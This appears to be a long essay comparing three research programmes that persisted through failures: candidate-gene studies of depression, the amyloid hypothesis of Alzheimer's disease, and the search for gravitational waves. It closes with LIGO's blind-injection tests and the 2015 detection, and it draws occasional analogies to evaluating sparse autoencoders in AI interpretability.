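Researchers tried to settle the question with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, but these disagreed as well. Two meta-analyses, of 5 and 10 studies, found no interaction, while two larger ones, of 56 and 81 studies, found strong evidence for it. Critics objected that the larger ones combined p-values in a way that let a study count as support even if its effect went in the opposite direction.

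Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, invited every group that had published on the question and had a large enough sample. They added unpublished data and had every group run the same analysis script on its own records, instead of relying on published results. They published the plan before starting. The 31 datasets covered 38,802 people. Stress and being female clearly raised the risk of depression, as expected, so known effects were detectable in the data. They did not find the interaction. For childhood maltreatment and lifetime depression, its odds ratio was 1.05, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.21. However, a meta-analysis of 51 studies from the same year, listed in *The serotonin theory of depression*, gave 1.18, with an interval that excluded 1.

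In *Bias in a protocol for a meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, Moffitt and Caspi (2014) had objected to the plan before anyone knew the results. They wanted to drop the analyses of lifetime depression, which can't show that the stress came first, and to include samples of fewer than 300 people. The objection to lifetime depression was reasonable, but Culverhouse and colleagues also found no interaction in the studies that had recorded the order of events. Including the smaller samples would have added the studies most likely to mislead. Two of the team's own analyses, of only 583 and 1,142 young adults, show this risk. Both gave p-values below 0.05 for the interaction, but stress appeared to protect people from depression.

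### Eighteen genes and half a million people

Border and colleagues then tested the wider hypothesis. They found 18 genes that had each featured in at least 10 studies of depression published from 1991 to 2016. For 16 of these genes, researchers had concentrated on one variant. The data came from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, which pools genetic data from many research groups. The combined data covered 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each analysis. UK Biobank had not measured 5-HTTLPR directly, so the team inferred it from neighbouring DNA, with an estimated accuracy of at least 92 per cent.

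Critics often complained that large studies defined depression too crudely, so the team used eight measures, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity, number of episodes and severe recurrent depression. They also tested whether each variant interacted with childhood trauma, adult trauma, recent trauma, poverty, or depression that followed a traumatic event. They registered most of the plan in advance. Their significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, was lenient because it corrected for the number of variants but not for the number of ways they tested each one.

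Only one of the 128 tests of direct effects passed the significance threshold. A variant of the gene COMT changed the severity of current depression by 1.7 per cent per copy, an effect that would take more than 100,000 people to detect reliably. Since 128 independent tests would produce 0.4 false positives on average at this threshold, one positive result is unremarkable. None of the 512 interaction tests passed. Childhood trauma raised the odds of lifetime depression by about 66 per cent, but the odds ratio for its interaction with 5-HTTLPR was 0.988, which is almost no effect.

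The team also examined all the common variants in each gene, in case earlier researchers had picked the right genes but the wrong variants. DRD2, a gene for a dopamine receptor, was associated with depression in the consortium's data but not in the UK Biobank. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes, after controlling for characteristics of the genes that might have distorted the comparison. The team also compared them with genes involved in height, type 2 diabetes and the connections between neurons.

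To check that their method could find real effects, Border and colleagues took the 16 strongest independent associations from the consortium's data and tested them in the UK Biobank. Three passed the threshold, within the two to seven they expected for effects so small. Their results therefore rule out candidate-gene effects as large as those reported in the older literature, but not tiny ones.

### The dispute over measuring stress

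Vrshek-Schallhorn and colleagues replied in *Large Sample Sizes Cannot Compensate for Mismeasured Environments in Gene-by-Environment Research*. They argued that researchers should measure stress through detailed interviews that establish how severe an event was and when it happened. By one estimate, questionnaires capture only 16 per cent of the variation in interview measures. Interviews also distinguish problems between people, such as a break-up, from other stress. If a gene has opposite effects for the two kinds of stress, combining them could hide those effects however large the sample.

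Border and colleagues had already simulated a dataset in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the traumatic events, and could still detect effects large enough for small studies to find. In *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses* (2019), they repeated the simulation with the critics' figure of 16 per cent for both stress and depression. They still had more than a 90 per cent chance of detecting an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.26. Effects in opposite directions would usually leave some direct effect, because they would rarely cancel exactly. Even if they did, depression scores should vary more among people with some versions of the gene than among people with others, and the team found no sign of this.

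This answer is convincing about the original findings. 5-HTTLPR could still interact weakly with some rare kind of stress, but an effect too small to detect in 115,000 people would also have been undetectable in most of the studies that reported it. *Highs and lows*, a later study of how people react to daily events, offers another defence, that the variant has larger effects on finer measures than on a diagnosis. That may be worth testing, but confirming it would not support the claims about depression.

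Border and colleagues also point out that the hypothesis changed after each failure, from a direct effect to one that depends on stress, and then to one that depends on the kind of stress. Revising a hypothesis can be reasonable. In OthelloGPT, the revision from "black and white" to "mine and yours" kept the hypothesis of linear features viable, and it led to new predictions that quickly succeeded. The revisions to the candidate-gene hypothesis mostly explained old failures, and the stress version also failed in large tests.

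### Genome-wide studies

Matthew Keller, the 2019 paper's senior author, stressed in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that depression is heritable, but through very many variants with tiny effects. Researchers now look for such variants with genome-wide association studies, which test millions of variants without choosing any for biological reasons. They accept an association only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Across about a million independent tests, this threshold lets through 0.05 false positives on average, compared with 50,000 at a threshold of 0.05. It also raises the sample needed to detect an odds ratio of 1.044 from about 34,100 people to about 172,000. Few research groups could recruit that many people alone, so they share data.

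*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) combined data from 688,808 people with depression and more than 4.3 million without it, from 29 countries. Common genetic variants together accounted for 8.4 per cent of the variation in risk, and a score that added up their effects explained at most 5.8 per cent in people of European ancestry. If one person with depression and one without were chosen at random, the person with depression would have the higher score 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The score did not predict depression in the largest sample of people with African ancestry.

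Researchers are now studying particular kinds of depression in the same way. *Scientists Studied DNA From 100,000 Depressed Teens* (Gray, 2026) describes a study that compared 106,684 people whose depression began in adolescence or early adulthood with 451,042 people without depression. The researchers found 66 variants in 19 regions of the genome. Here too, the genetic scores explained little of the difference between individuals and can't reliably predict which teenagers will become depressed.

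The biological reasoning behind the candidate genes had some merit. DRD2 had the strongest association of the 18,737 genes tested in the 2025 study, although a neighbouring gene might explain part of that signal. The associations also clustered in genes that antidepressants act on. The mistake was to expect a single common variant to have an effect large enough to detect in a study of a few hundred people. The new results are much more reliable but harder to turn into an explanation, and the consortium says the biological mechanisms of depression remain largely unidentified.

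### Borrowed support and late controls

Much of the work that made 5-HTTLPR look well established did not retest the original claim. A cost-effectiveness analysis takes the gene's effect as an input, so its result can't be evidence that the effect exists. Imaging studies could have supported the claim independently, but only if they were large enough to be reliable. Many papers also lacked independent data. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment* covered 315 studies of genes and environments, 219 of which used samples that also appeared in other reports.

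Researchers were late to compare the candidate genes with other genes. Border and colleagues accept that the candidates were defensible choices in the 1990s and early 2000s, when nobody could have compared them with the whole genome. But a laboratory with stored DNA could have measured a few arbitrary variants in the same people and run the same analyses on them, much as Korznikov and colleagues later compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. If the arbitrary variants had appeared to interact with stress about as often as 5-HTTLPR did, researchers would have had reason to doubt the method years earlier.

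Such controls matter even in very large samples, where associations are easy to find. In the 2025 study, 1,568 of the 18,737 genes were associated with depression, so 18 genes picked at random would include one or two of them on average. A researcher with a plausible biological explanation for linking one of those genes to depression could take the association as confirmation.

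## The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease

The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease had much better genetic support from the start than the candidate-gene hypothesis, which collapsed once researchers tested it on enough people. Yet drugs based on the amyloid hypothesis failed for about twenty years before two slowed the disease slightly. Some researchers think this history vindicates persistence, while others see it as a sign of how much the field neglected in the meantime.

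### Why amyloid was a reasonable suspect

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta and tangles of another protein, tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the plaques come first. *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis 2.0 for Alzheimer's Disease and Aging-Associated Cognitive Decline* quotes their claim that tangles, cell loss and dementia "follow as the direct result of this deposition".

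Cells make amyloid-beta by cutting a longer protein, APP, with two enzymes. Geneticists found families in which a mutation in the APP gene altered this process, and relatives who inherited it developed Alzheimer's disease unusually young. They later found mutations with similar effects in two genes for one of the enzymes. In 2012 an Icelandic team described an APP mutation that reduces amyloid-beta production and protects carriers from the disease.

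This evidence is far stronger than anything researchers had for 5-HTTLPR, because nearly everyone with one of the harmful mutations becomes ill. But fewer than one patient in a hundred has one, so the families are evidence that amyloid can start the disease, but not that it usually does. Other findings fit the hypothesis less well. Costa and Liloia (2025), in *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?*, cite a study in which more than 60 per cent of people over 85 had significant amyloid but fewer than 10 per cent developed dementia. Symptoms also follow the spread of tangles more closely than the amount of plaque.

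Hardy later said that the 1992 article took perhaps a week to write and that he meant it as a research agenda, according to *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis*.

### Mice, scans and a vaccine

Researchers gave mice human genes with the harmful mutations, and the mice developed plaques. *Amylin and Secretases in the Pathology and Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease* describes how Schenk and colleagues vaccinated such mice against amyloid-beta in 1999 and prevented the plaques. Blocking one of the cutting enzymes also reversed symptoms in animals.

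These results encouraged drug companies but provided little evidence about ordinary patients, because helping a mouse bred to make too much amyloid shows only that amyloid harms that mouse. In people, vaccination cleared plaques from some patients' brains, but *Intracellular amyloid hypothesis for ultra‐early phase pathology of Alzheimer's disease* reports that these patients' records showed no improvement in symptoms.

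Brain scans were a more lasting advance. Doctors inject a radioactive tracer that sticks to plaques and measure the signal in centiloids, where 0 is the average for healthy young adults and 100 is typical of mild Alzheimer's dementia. A score up to about 20 counts as negative. Scans can confirm that a trial participant has plaques and that a drug removes them. Early trials often lacked both checks. *An anti-amyloid therapy works for Alzheimer's disease* (Hardy and Mummery, 2023) cites estimates that doctors who diagnose the disease without such tests are right only about 70 per cent of the time.

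### Failures, then two modest successes

In *The amyloid hypothesis in Alzheimer disease* (February 2022), Karran and De Strooper counted 15 drugs that had, over roughly a decade, reached phase 3, the large trials that normally precede approval. Eleven had clearly failed. Semagecestat and verubecestat, which block enzymes that help produce amyloid-beta, made patients decline faster, probably because the enzymes have other functions in the body. Solanezumab, an antibody that binds loose amyloid-beta but not plaque, went through four phase 3 trials without reducing plaque or slowing decline.

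Aducanumab removes plaque. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials in March 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. That October, it announced that fuller data showed a benefit in one trial, Emerge, but not in the other, Engage. Advisers to the US regulator, the FDA, voted on whether the evidence showed that the drug worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes, and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, reasoning that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen has since withdrawn it.

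Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, gave a clearer result in late 2022. Its trial, Clarity AD, measured decline in memory and everyday functioning on a scale from 0 to 18. Over 18 months, patients on placebo declined by 1.66 points and those on lecanemab by 1.21. The difference of 0.45 points is 27 per cent of the placebo group's decline but only 2.5 per cent of the scale. If decline is steady, treated patients declined as much in 18 months as the placebo group did in 13. Hardy and Mummery put the placebo group's time at 15 months, so the estimated delay is three to five months.

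A trial of Eli Lilly's donanemab in 1,736 people followed in 2023. Those on donanemab declined by 1.72 points, compared with 2.42 for those on placebo, so their decline was 29 per cent slower.

Both drugs can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain. Swelling appeared on the scans of 12.6 per cent of people on lecanemab and 24 per cent of those on donanemab, compared with about 2 per cent on placebo. Most people with swelling had no symptoms, but investigators linked three deaths to donanemab.

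The following table shows how much plaque the main drugs removed.

| Drug and trial | Plaque removed (centiloids) | Average level at the end | Effect on decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bapineuzumab, higher dose | 5 | Still high | None |
| Verubecestat | 20 | Still high | Faster |
| Aducanumab, Engage | 54 | 37 | None |
| Aducanumab, Emerge | 64 | 21 | Slower at the high dose |
| Gantenerumab, two trials reported in 2022 | 56 and 66 more than placebo | Negative in about 27% of people | None significant |
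| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 55 (59 more than placebo) | 23 | 27% slower |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 87 | Below 20 | 29% slower |

### A prediction made in advance

Karran and De Strooper published their review before phase 3 results were available for lecanemab or high-dose gantenerumab. They argued that amyloid above a threshold does harm by speeding up the spread of tau, which then damages neurons. On this account, patients benefit only some time after a drug has reduced plaque to about 20 centiloids. A drug that clears plaque slowly could therefore fail in an 18-month trial even if it would eventually help.

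Lecanemab and donanemab reduced plaque to around that level and slowed decline, while gantenerumab left most participants well above it and did not slow decline. Hardy and Mummery called these outcomes largely predictable from this model. In *Anti-amyloid therapies work for Alzheimer's disease* (2023), Hardy declared that the argument about whether the drugs slow the disease was settled.

The prediction deserves credit, since anyone who thought amyloid irrelevant would have expected lecanemab to fail too. But it was less risky than it looks, because smaller trials of lecanemab and donanemab had already given encouraging results. The review did not predict that gantenerumab would fail, and in an earlier study of the drug, about half the participants had negative amyloid scans after two years on high doses. The explanation for gantenerumab's failure depends on scans made during the trials.

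The proposed threshold has also changed. Hardy and Mummery thought benefit appeared at about 40 centiloids, but Engage ended at 37 with no benefit, so their figure fits the Engage result only if the delay is long enough. They counted the difference between the Emerge and Engage results as support for the model, although Karran and De Strooper had thought the trials' plaque levels were too close to explain the different results.

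Hardy's 2026 summary of the record, that successful therapies remove amyloid and unsuccessful ones do not, is too simple. Gantenerumab failed even though it removed about as much plaque, compared with placebo, as lecanemab, which succeeded. Lecanemab removed plaque faster and left less of it, which may explain the different outcomes, but with so few drugs to compare, other differences between the drugs could also be responsible.

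### Telling a productive rescue from an empty one

Each failure could mean that either the hypothesis or the test was flawed, which is the Duhem-Quine problem again. Karran and De Strooper admit that their field usually blamed the test, and that a poorly defined hypothesis "is not readily falsified". They contrast this with the hypothesis that a drug will help patients by blocking a known receptor. Researchers can use a brain scan to confirm that the drug occupies the receptor, and if patients still don't improve, the hypothesis was wrong. Researchers had not agreed on which form of amyloid to remove or how removing it would help.

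The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished research programmes whose revisions lead to new discoveries from those whose revisions only absorb bad news. Costa and Liloia put the amyloid hypothesis in the second group. This is fair to some of its revisions, but not to all of them:

- **Too little removal.** Supporters predicted that drugs that cleared plaque thoroughly would slow decline. Two drugs have now done so, which makes this the most productive of the revisions.
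- **Wrong form of amyloid.** Some researchers blame small soluble clumps rather than plaques. Lecanemab's developers designed it to target such clumps, but it also clears plaque, so its success can't distinguish the two ideas. Karran and De Strooper note that the rationale for the drug changed during its development.
- **Poor entry into the brain.** *Advancements and Challenges in Antiamyloid Therapy for Alzheimer's Disease* mentions this explanation for earlier failures. Roche is testing it with trontinemab, which attaches gantenerumab's design to a carrier that takes it into the brain. This is a good test because the antibody is largely the same.
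- **Too late.** If the damage becomes self-sustaining, drugs should work best before symptoms appear. Nobody has yet confirmed this.

Donanemab's trial supports the last explanation less than its percentages seem to. The drug slowed decline by 36 per cent in people with less tau, compared with 29 per cent overall, but the benefit in points was almost the same, at 0.67 for people with less tau and 0.70 overall. The percentage was higher mainly because people with less tau declined more slowly on placebo.

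Trials in people without symptoms are harder to run, because a drug can't show a benefit if the participants don't decline during the trial. In a four-year trial of gantenerumab in families with inherited mutations, the participants who began without symptoms didn't decline. Lilly's TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, which tests donanemab in about 3,000 people who have amyloid but no symptoms, is due to finish in November 2027.

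If treatment failed in these participants too, supporters could still say it began too late, because amyloid starts to build up around twenty years before symptoms. To rule out that explanation, they would have to specify now how early treatment must begin. Researchers who blame an SAE's failures on too small a dictionary should likewise specify how large it would have to be and what the SAE should then be able to do.

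### Whether patients benefit

The two approved drugs succeeded by the standards of their own trials, but specialists disagree about whether patients would notice the benefit. In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The reviewers concluded that antibodies against amyloid make little or no difference to memory and thinking after 18 months. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people treated, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers recommended that researchers turn to other mechanisms.

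Critics objected that the review averaged good drugs with bad ones. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) counts 12 trials of drugs that missed their main goal, three of aducanumab, and only one each of lecanemab and donanemab. De Strooper said that this turned progress into "statistical noise". He and Hardy have both advised Eisai and Lilly, according to Andrews in the UK Dementia Research Institute's response, but their objection is sound. An average over drugs that mostly left plaque in place is weak evidence about drugs that remove it. It also cannot establish the reviewers' claim that plaque removal is unrelated to benefit, because testing that requires comparing trials by how much plaque each drug cleared.

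Critics can make the case against the drugs from the individual trials alone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease*, Robert Howard of University College London put the benefits in those trials at about 2 per cent of the range of the tests. Susan Kohlhaas of Alzheimer's Research UK replied that there is no agreed definition of a meaningful benefit and that families value even a few months.

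A small benefit would matter more if it grew. After the main trials, people on placebo could switch to the drug. If the drug changes the course of the disease, those who started earlier should stay ahead, but if it only relieves symptoms, those who switched later should catch up. Howard says that after three years there is no difference between the groups. Lilly reports a growing benefit from donanemab over the same period. But according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Extended Phase III Trial of Alzheimer's Drug Showed Growing Benefit*, the comparison was with untreated people from a different study, who may have differed from those in the trial. Lilly also says that people who started earlier were less likely to progress to the next stage, which conflicts with Howard's account.

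Regulators have also been divided. The United States has approved both drugs. European regulators first rejected them, then approved them in 2025, though donanemab's licence excludes people with two copies of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling. In Britain, NICE, which decides whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, turned both down. The makers appealed successfully, and Marshall (2026), in *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*, reports that they were negotiating with NICE in July after a fourth committee meeting.

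### Whether amyloid crowded out other ideas

Many researchers who worked on other causes believe that the hypothesis delayed progress in the field by decades. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT on interviews with more than two dozen scientists, many of whom said that supporters of the hypothesis had blocked their grants, papers and promotions. Costa and Liloia also write about preferential funding and biased journals, but give no figures. Karl Herrup, in *Fallacies in Neuroscience*, suggests that people whose salaries depend on the hypothesis will struggle to see its weaknesses.

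Charles Piller reported in Science in 2022 that the US National Institutes of Health spent about $1.6 billion that year on projects that mention amyloid, around half of its Alzheimer's budget. But a project can mention amyloid while studying inflammation or arguing against the hypothesis. Showing that amyloid research crowded out other work would require evidence that reviewers rejected other proposals of similar quality, and grant agencies rarely publish rejected applications. The interviews are evidence that this happened to some people, but they don't show how often.

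On the opposite reading, the critics would have stopped the research too soon. In 2014 Castello, Jeppson and Soriano wrote in *Moving beyond anti-amyloid therapy for the prevention and treatment of Alzheimer's disease* that it was no longer unreasonable to suggest halting further work on anti-amyloid therapies. If companies had stopped then, they would never have run the Clarity AD trial, and nobody would know that clearing plaque slows decline at all. But this success doesn't show that the money was well spent, because nobody knows what it would have achieved elsewhere.

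An early hint comes from diranersen, a rival drug that reduces the production of tau. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that in a phase 2 trial, people on the lowest dose declined 38 per cent less over 96 weeks than those first given placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. This is more than twice lecanemab's effect, but the trials differed. Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*, also points out that higher doses did no better, which is odd if the drug works as intended. Even if diranersen succeeds, that would not prove that amyloid research had held back work on tau, because the drug relies on a gene-silencing method that took decades to develop for reasons unrelated to amyloid research.

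### The retracted paper

Some accounts of this history blame fraud. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné and colleagues reported in Nature that they had isolated a type of amyloid-beta clump, Aβ*56, from mouse brains, and that it impaired memory when they injected it into young rats. Piller's 2022 article described signs that someone had altered the images in the Nature paper, and the journal retracted the paper in 2024.

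Other scientists had cited the paper more than 2,000 times, and it helped make soluble clumps a popular subject, so it probably did waste effort. Its retraction removes one piece of support for one version of the amyloid hypothesis, but the hypothesis didn't depend on it. The hypothesis was already 14 years old when the paper appeared, and the evidence from families with mutations was independent of it. None of the antibodies in the table was designed to target Aβ*56, which several laboratories had trouble finding.

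### What a partial success shows

The 1992 hypothesis claimed that amyloid starts the disease and causes the tangles, and that dementia follows. The trials address only part of this. In two large randomised trials, removing amyloid slowed decline in people with early symptoms. This is good evidence that amyloid still contributes to decline at that stage, but it doesn't show that amyloid started the disease in those people.

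They also limit how much of the decline amyloid can be causing at that stage. Patients whose plaque had fallen to around 20 centiloids still declined at about 70 per cent of the usual rate. Either another process, such as tau pathology, had become self-sustaining by then, or amyloid was never the main cause in most patients. In *Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), Hardy calls for studies of treated patients' brains after death to find the cause of this remaining decline.

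Amyloid research also shows that a tool can work as designed, and rest on a hypothesis that is at least partly true, without being very useful. Donanemab removes nearly all the plaque, as intended, but the benefit to patients is small. Karran and De Strooper therefore treat plaque removal as a sign that a drug has reached its target, not that it works. Similarly, a good reconstruction score shows that an SAE reproduces a model's activations, but not that the SAE is useful.

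## Gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists also spent decades building instruments for something nobody had directly detected, and in this case they eventually detected it. In 1916 Einstein predicted gravitational waves from general relativity, his theory of gravity. These waves are ripples that stretch space in one direction while squeezing it in the perpendicular one. Physicists measure a wave's strength by its strain, the fraction by which it changes a length. Two black holes merging at the centre of our galaxy would cause a strain of about 10⁻¹⁸ on Earth, changing the length of a metre by about a thousandth of the width of a proton.

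### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland was the first to look for gravitational waves. He hung aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne in vacuum tanks and fitted them with crystals that turn vibrations into voltages. A wave of about 1,660 cycles per second should make such a bar ring. Heat also makes bars vibrate at random, so Weber looked for sudden vibrations that occurred at the same time in two bars about 1,000 kilometres apart. In 1969 he announced 17 such coincidences in 81 days. *Bars and Measures* (Bartusiak, 2000) describes how Weber checked them by delaying one bar's signal. The number of coincidences fell, which suggested that they weren't all due to chance.

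About ten groups tried to repeat the result. Theorists soon had doubts, because Weber reported about one event a day and thought they came from the galactic centre. To be detectable from that distance, each event would have to convert roughly the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves, and at that rate the galaxy would have run out of mass long ago.

The other groups found nothing, but Weber could answer that their detectors differed from his. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) explains why physicists had nevertheless rejected Weber's claim by 1975. Six experiments had failed to find the waves, and the groups had exchanged data and programs to check one another. They still found nothing when they analyzed their own data with Weber's preferred method. When they put pulses of known energy into their bars, their own method detected the pulses and Weber's did not.

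A programming error had also created some of his coincidences. He had reported others with another laboratory's detector, but the two laboratories' clocks were set to different time zones, so the recordings were four hours apart. His critics Richard Garwin and James Levine showed by simulation that adjusting the detection threshold to maximise the result could produce a signal from pure noise, much as choosing among analyses produced false associations in depression genetics.

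Weber was right that gravitational waves exist, but his claim to have detected them was wrong. The claim was still useful. *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) credits it with drawing in the groups that established the field.

### A shrinking orbit

Better evidence came from radio astronomy. In 1975 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor reported the discovery of PSR B1913+16, a pair of neutron stars (the collapsed cores of dead stars) that orbit each other every 7.75 hours. One is a pulsar, whose regular radio pulses serve as a clock. If the pair gives off gravitational waves, it loses energy, so the orbit should shrink and its period P should get shorter. Theorists had derived the rate in 1963, before anyone knew of such a system:

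change in P per second = −(192π/5) × (2πT/P)^(5/3) × f(e) × m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)^(1/3)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses in units of the Sun's mass, and T is a constant, 4.925 microseconds. The factor f(e) depends on how elongated the orbit is and is about 11.9 for this pair. With masses of 1.438 and 1.390, the period should shorten by 2.40 × 10⁻¹² seconds every second, or about 76 microseconds a year.

Astronomers calculate the masses from other relativistic effects on the pulses, so they can't adjust them to make the predicted rate at which the orbit shrinks fit the observed one. In *Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16*, Weisberg and Huang (2016) used 9,257 measurements of pulse arrival times. After a correction of about 1 per cent for motion within the galaxy, they found that the observed rate was 0.9983 ± 0.0016 times the predicted one.

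Taylor and Joel Weisberg had published earlier comparisons in the 1980s, so physicists already had good evidence for the waves when they asked for money to build large detectors. That evidence didn't show that anyone could detect the waves on Earth.

### What the theory fixed in advance

A pair of neutron stars or black holes close to merging should produce a "chirp", a wave whose frequency f rises faster and faster. General relativity gives the rate of increase:

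ḟ = (96/5) × π^(8/3) × (GM/c³)^(5/3) × f^(11/3)

G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. M is the chirp mass, a combination of the two masses equal to (m₁m₂)^(3/5)/(m₁ + m₂)^(1/5). Given M, the formula predicts how the frequency rises until shortly before the merger. The rise from 35 cycles per second to the merger takes about 0.2 seconds for a chirp mass of 30 Suns and about 35 seconds for two typical neutron stars. Physicists could not calculate the merger itself accurately until computer simulations improved in the 2000s, so the first plans for large detectors relied on an incomplete waveform.

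The waves' expected strength was less certain. A wave's strain is inversely proportional to its distance from the source, so the required sensitivity depended on how far away the nearest mergers were likely to be. Relativity doesn't predict how often stars form such pairs, and astronomers had only rough estimates.

Rainer Weiss of MIT proposed to measure the strain with an interferometer, which splits a laser beam, sends the halves along two perpendicular arms and recombines them. A wave makes one arm longer than the other by

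difference in length = strain × arm length.

A strain of 10⁻²¹ changes the difference in length between two 4-kilometre arms by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. By 1972 Weiss had identified the main sources of noise and proposed ways to control them.

### The argument over funding

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for prototypes and a feasibility study before it supported a full-size observatory. *Dissonant Chords* (Bartusiak, 2000) describes a prototype at Caltech with 40-metre arms, whose sensitivity improved from a strain of 10⁻¹⁵ in the early 1980s to 10⁻¹⁸ by 1994. In 1986 the NSF convened a panel that included Garwin, who doubted that it was time to build anything so large. The panel unanimously recommended two large interferometers, because one alone couldn't distinguish a wave from a local disturbance.

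The resulting proposal, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), would cost $211 million, twice the NSF's annual budget for astronomy. Many astronomers wanted the money to go to telescopes, which they knew would work. Anthony Tyson, who had searched for gravitational waves with his own bar detectors, told Congress that LIGO needed up to 100,000 times the prototype's sensitivity and was premature. The astrophysicist Joseph Silk predicted that observing black-hole mergers would require a second, much more expensive generation of detectors. LIGO's supporters answered that only detectors with long arms could reach the required sensitivity, and that cancelling LIGO wouldn't necessarily free the money for other science.

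In 1990 Congress refused to pay for LIGO's construction and allowed only $500,000 for research, according to *LIGO* (AIP's FYI, 1999). A year later it granted the full $23.5 million the NSF had requested. *How To Kill A Gravitational Wave* (Inside Science, 2016) attributes LIGO's survival more to politics than to its scientific merits, since its sites in Louisiana and Washington state gave it allies in Congress. LIGO's success is therefore only weak evidence that Congress was good at judging risky science.

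### Years without a detection

Tyson and Silk were largely right about the first detectors, which began observing in 2002 and found nothing. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) analysed 2009 and 2010 data from LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. The detectors could have picked up merging neutron stars up to 130 million light years away.

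Knowing this range let the researchers turn the lack of detections into a limit. If mergers occur at an average rate R per unit of volume and time, the chance of seeing none in a volume V over a time T is e^(−RVT). This is 10 per cent when

R = 2.3 / (V × T),

so higher rates are unlikely. The limits were still 100 to 1,000 times the rates that astronomers expected. Finding nothing was therefore no surprise, and it wasn't evidence against relativity.

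The plan allowed for this, because engineers could install better lasers, mirrors and suspensions at the same sites. Congress had approved the upgrade, Advanced LIGO, in 2008. A detector that is ten times as sensitive can detect sources ten times as far away, so it covers 1,000 times the volume, roughly enough to expect detections at the estimated merger rates. Before the upgrade, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration wrote in *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* that the advanced detectors would "certainly find the waves". Years without a detection at full sensitivity would have contradicted that forecast. Since the pulsar made it unlikely that the waves didn't exist, physicists would have had to question either the estimated merger rates or the detectors.

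### The sealed envelope

LIGO used blind injections to test the detectors and the people analysing their data. As Katsavounidis (2021) explains in *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”*, three or four people secretly decided whether to add false signals by moving the mirrors, and recorded their choices in an "envelope". The detectors' data channels contained traces of any injection, but the analysts promised not to look for these traces.

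On 16 September 2010 a strong chirp appeared in both LIGO detectors. Analysts noticed it within minutes and asked partners to point telescopes at its apparent source in the constellation Canis Major, which gave the signal its nickname, the Big Dog. They then had to estimate how often noise alone would produce such a signal in both detectors at once.

They did this by shifting one detector's data in time by multiples of 5 seconds. A real wave crosses from one site to the other in at most 10 milliseconds, so coincidences in the shifted data are accidental. Abadie and colleagues used every possible shift of four months of data to create the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. Five accidental coincidences were at least as strong as the Big Dog, a rate of one every 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, and a false alarm could have occurred in any of them, they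 put the overall rate at one in about 7,000 years.

A second search, which didn't assume a waveform, also picked up the Big Dog. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012) estimates that noise would produce an event that strong in this search once every 1.1 years, too often to count as a detection. Searching for a precisely predicted waveform made the same event convincing.

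The collaborations wrote a paper announcing a discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, with about 300 people in the room, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was a false one that had been injected. The analysts had found it but placed it in the wrong part of the sky and mistaken a neutron star and a black hole for two black holes. Both mistakes came from bugs in the software that created the injection, and the team got the right answers after accounting for those bugs.

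The possibility of an injection also protected against wishful thinking. According to slides from LIGO (2017), it gave every scientist a reason to doubt their first opinion, whether they hoped for a Nobel Prize or assumed the signal was fake. But Katsavounidis notes that the exercises took a lot of time and that analysts may search less keenly if a signal could be fake. Injections also test only for signals that someone thought to simulate.

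### September 2015

On 14 September 2015, a signal reached Advanced LIGO's detector in Livingston, Louisiana, and 6.9 milliseconds later the one in Hanford, Washington. In their best frequency range, the detectors were 3 to 5 times as sensitive as those of initial LIGO. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016) reported that the signal's frequency rose from 35 to 250 cycles per second and its strain peaked at 10⁻²¹. Weber's bars could detect strains only down to about 10⁻¹⁶.

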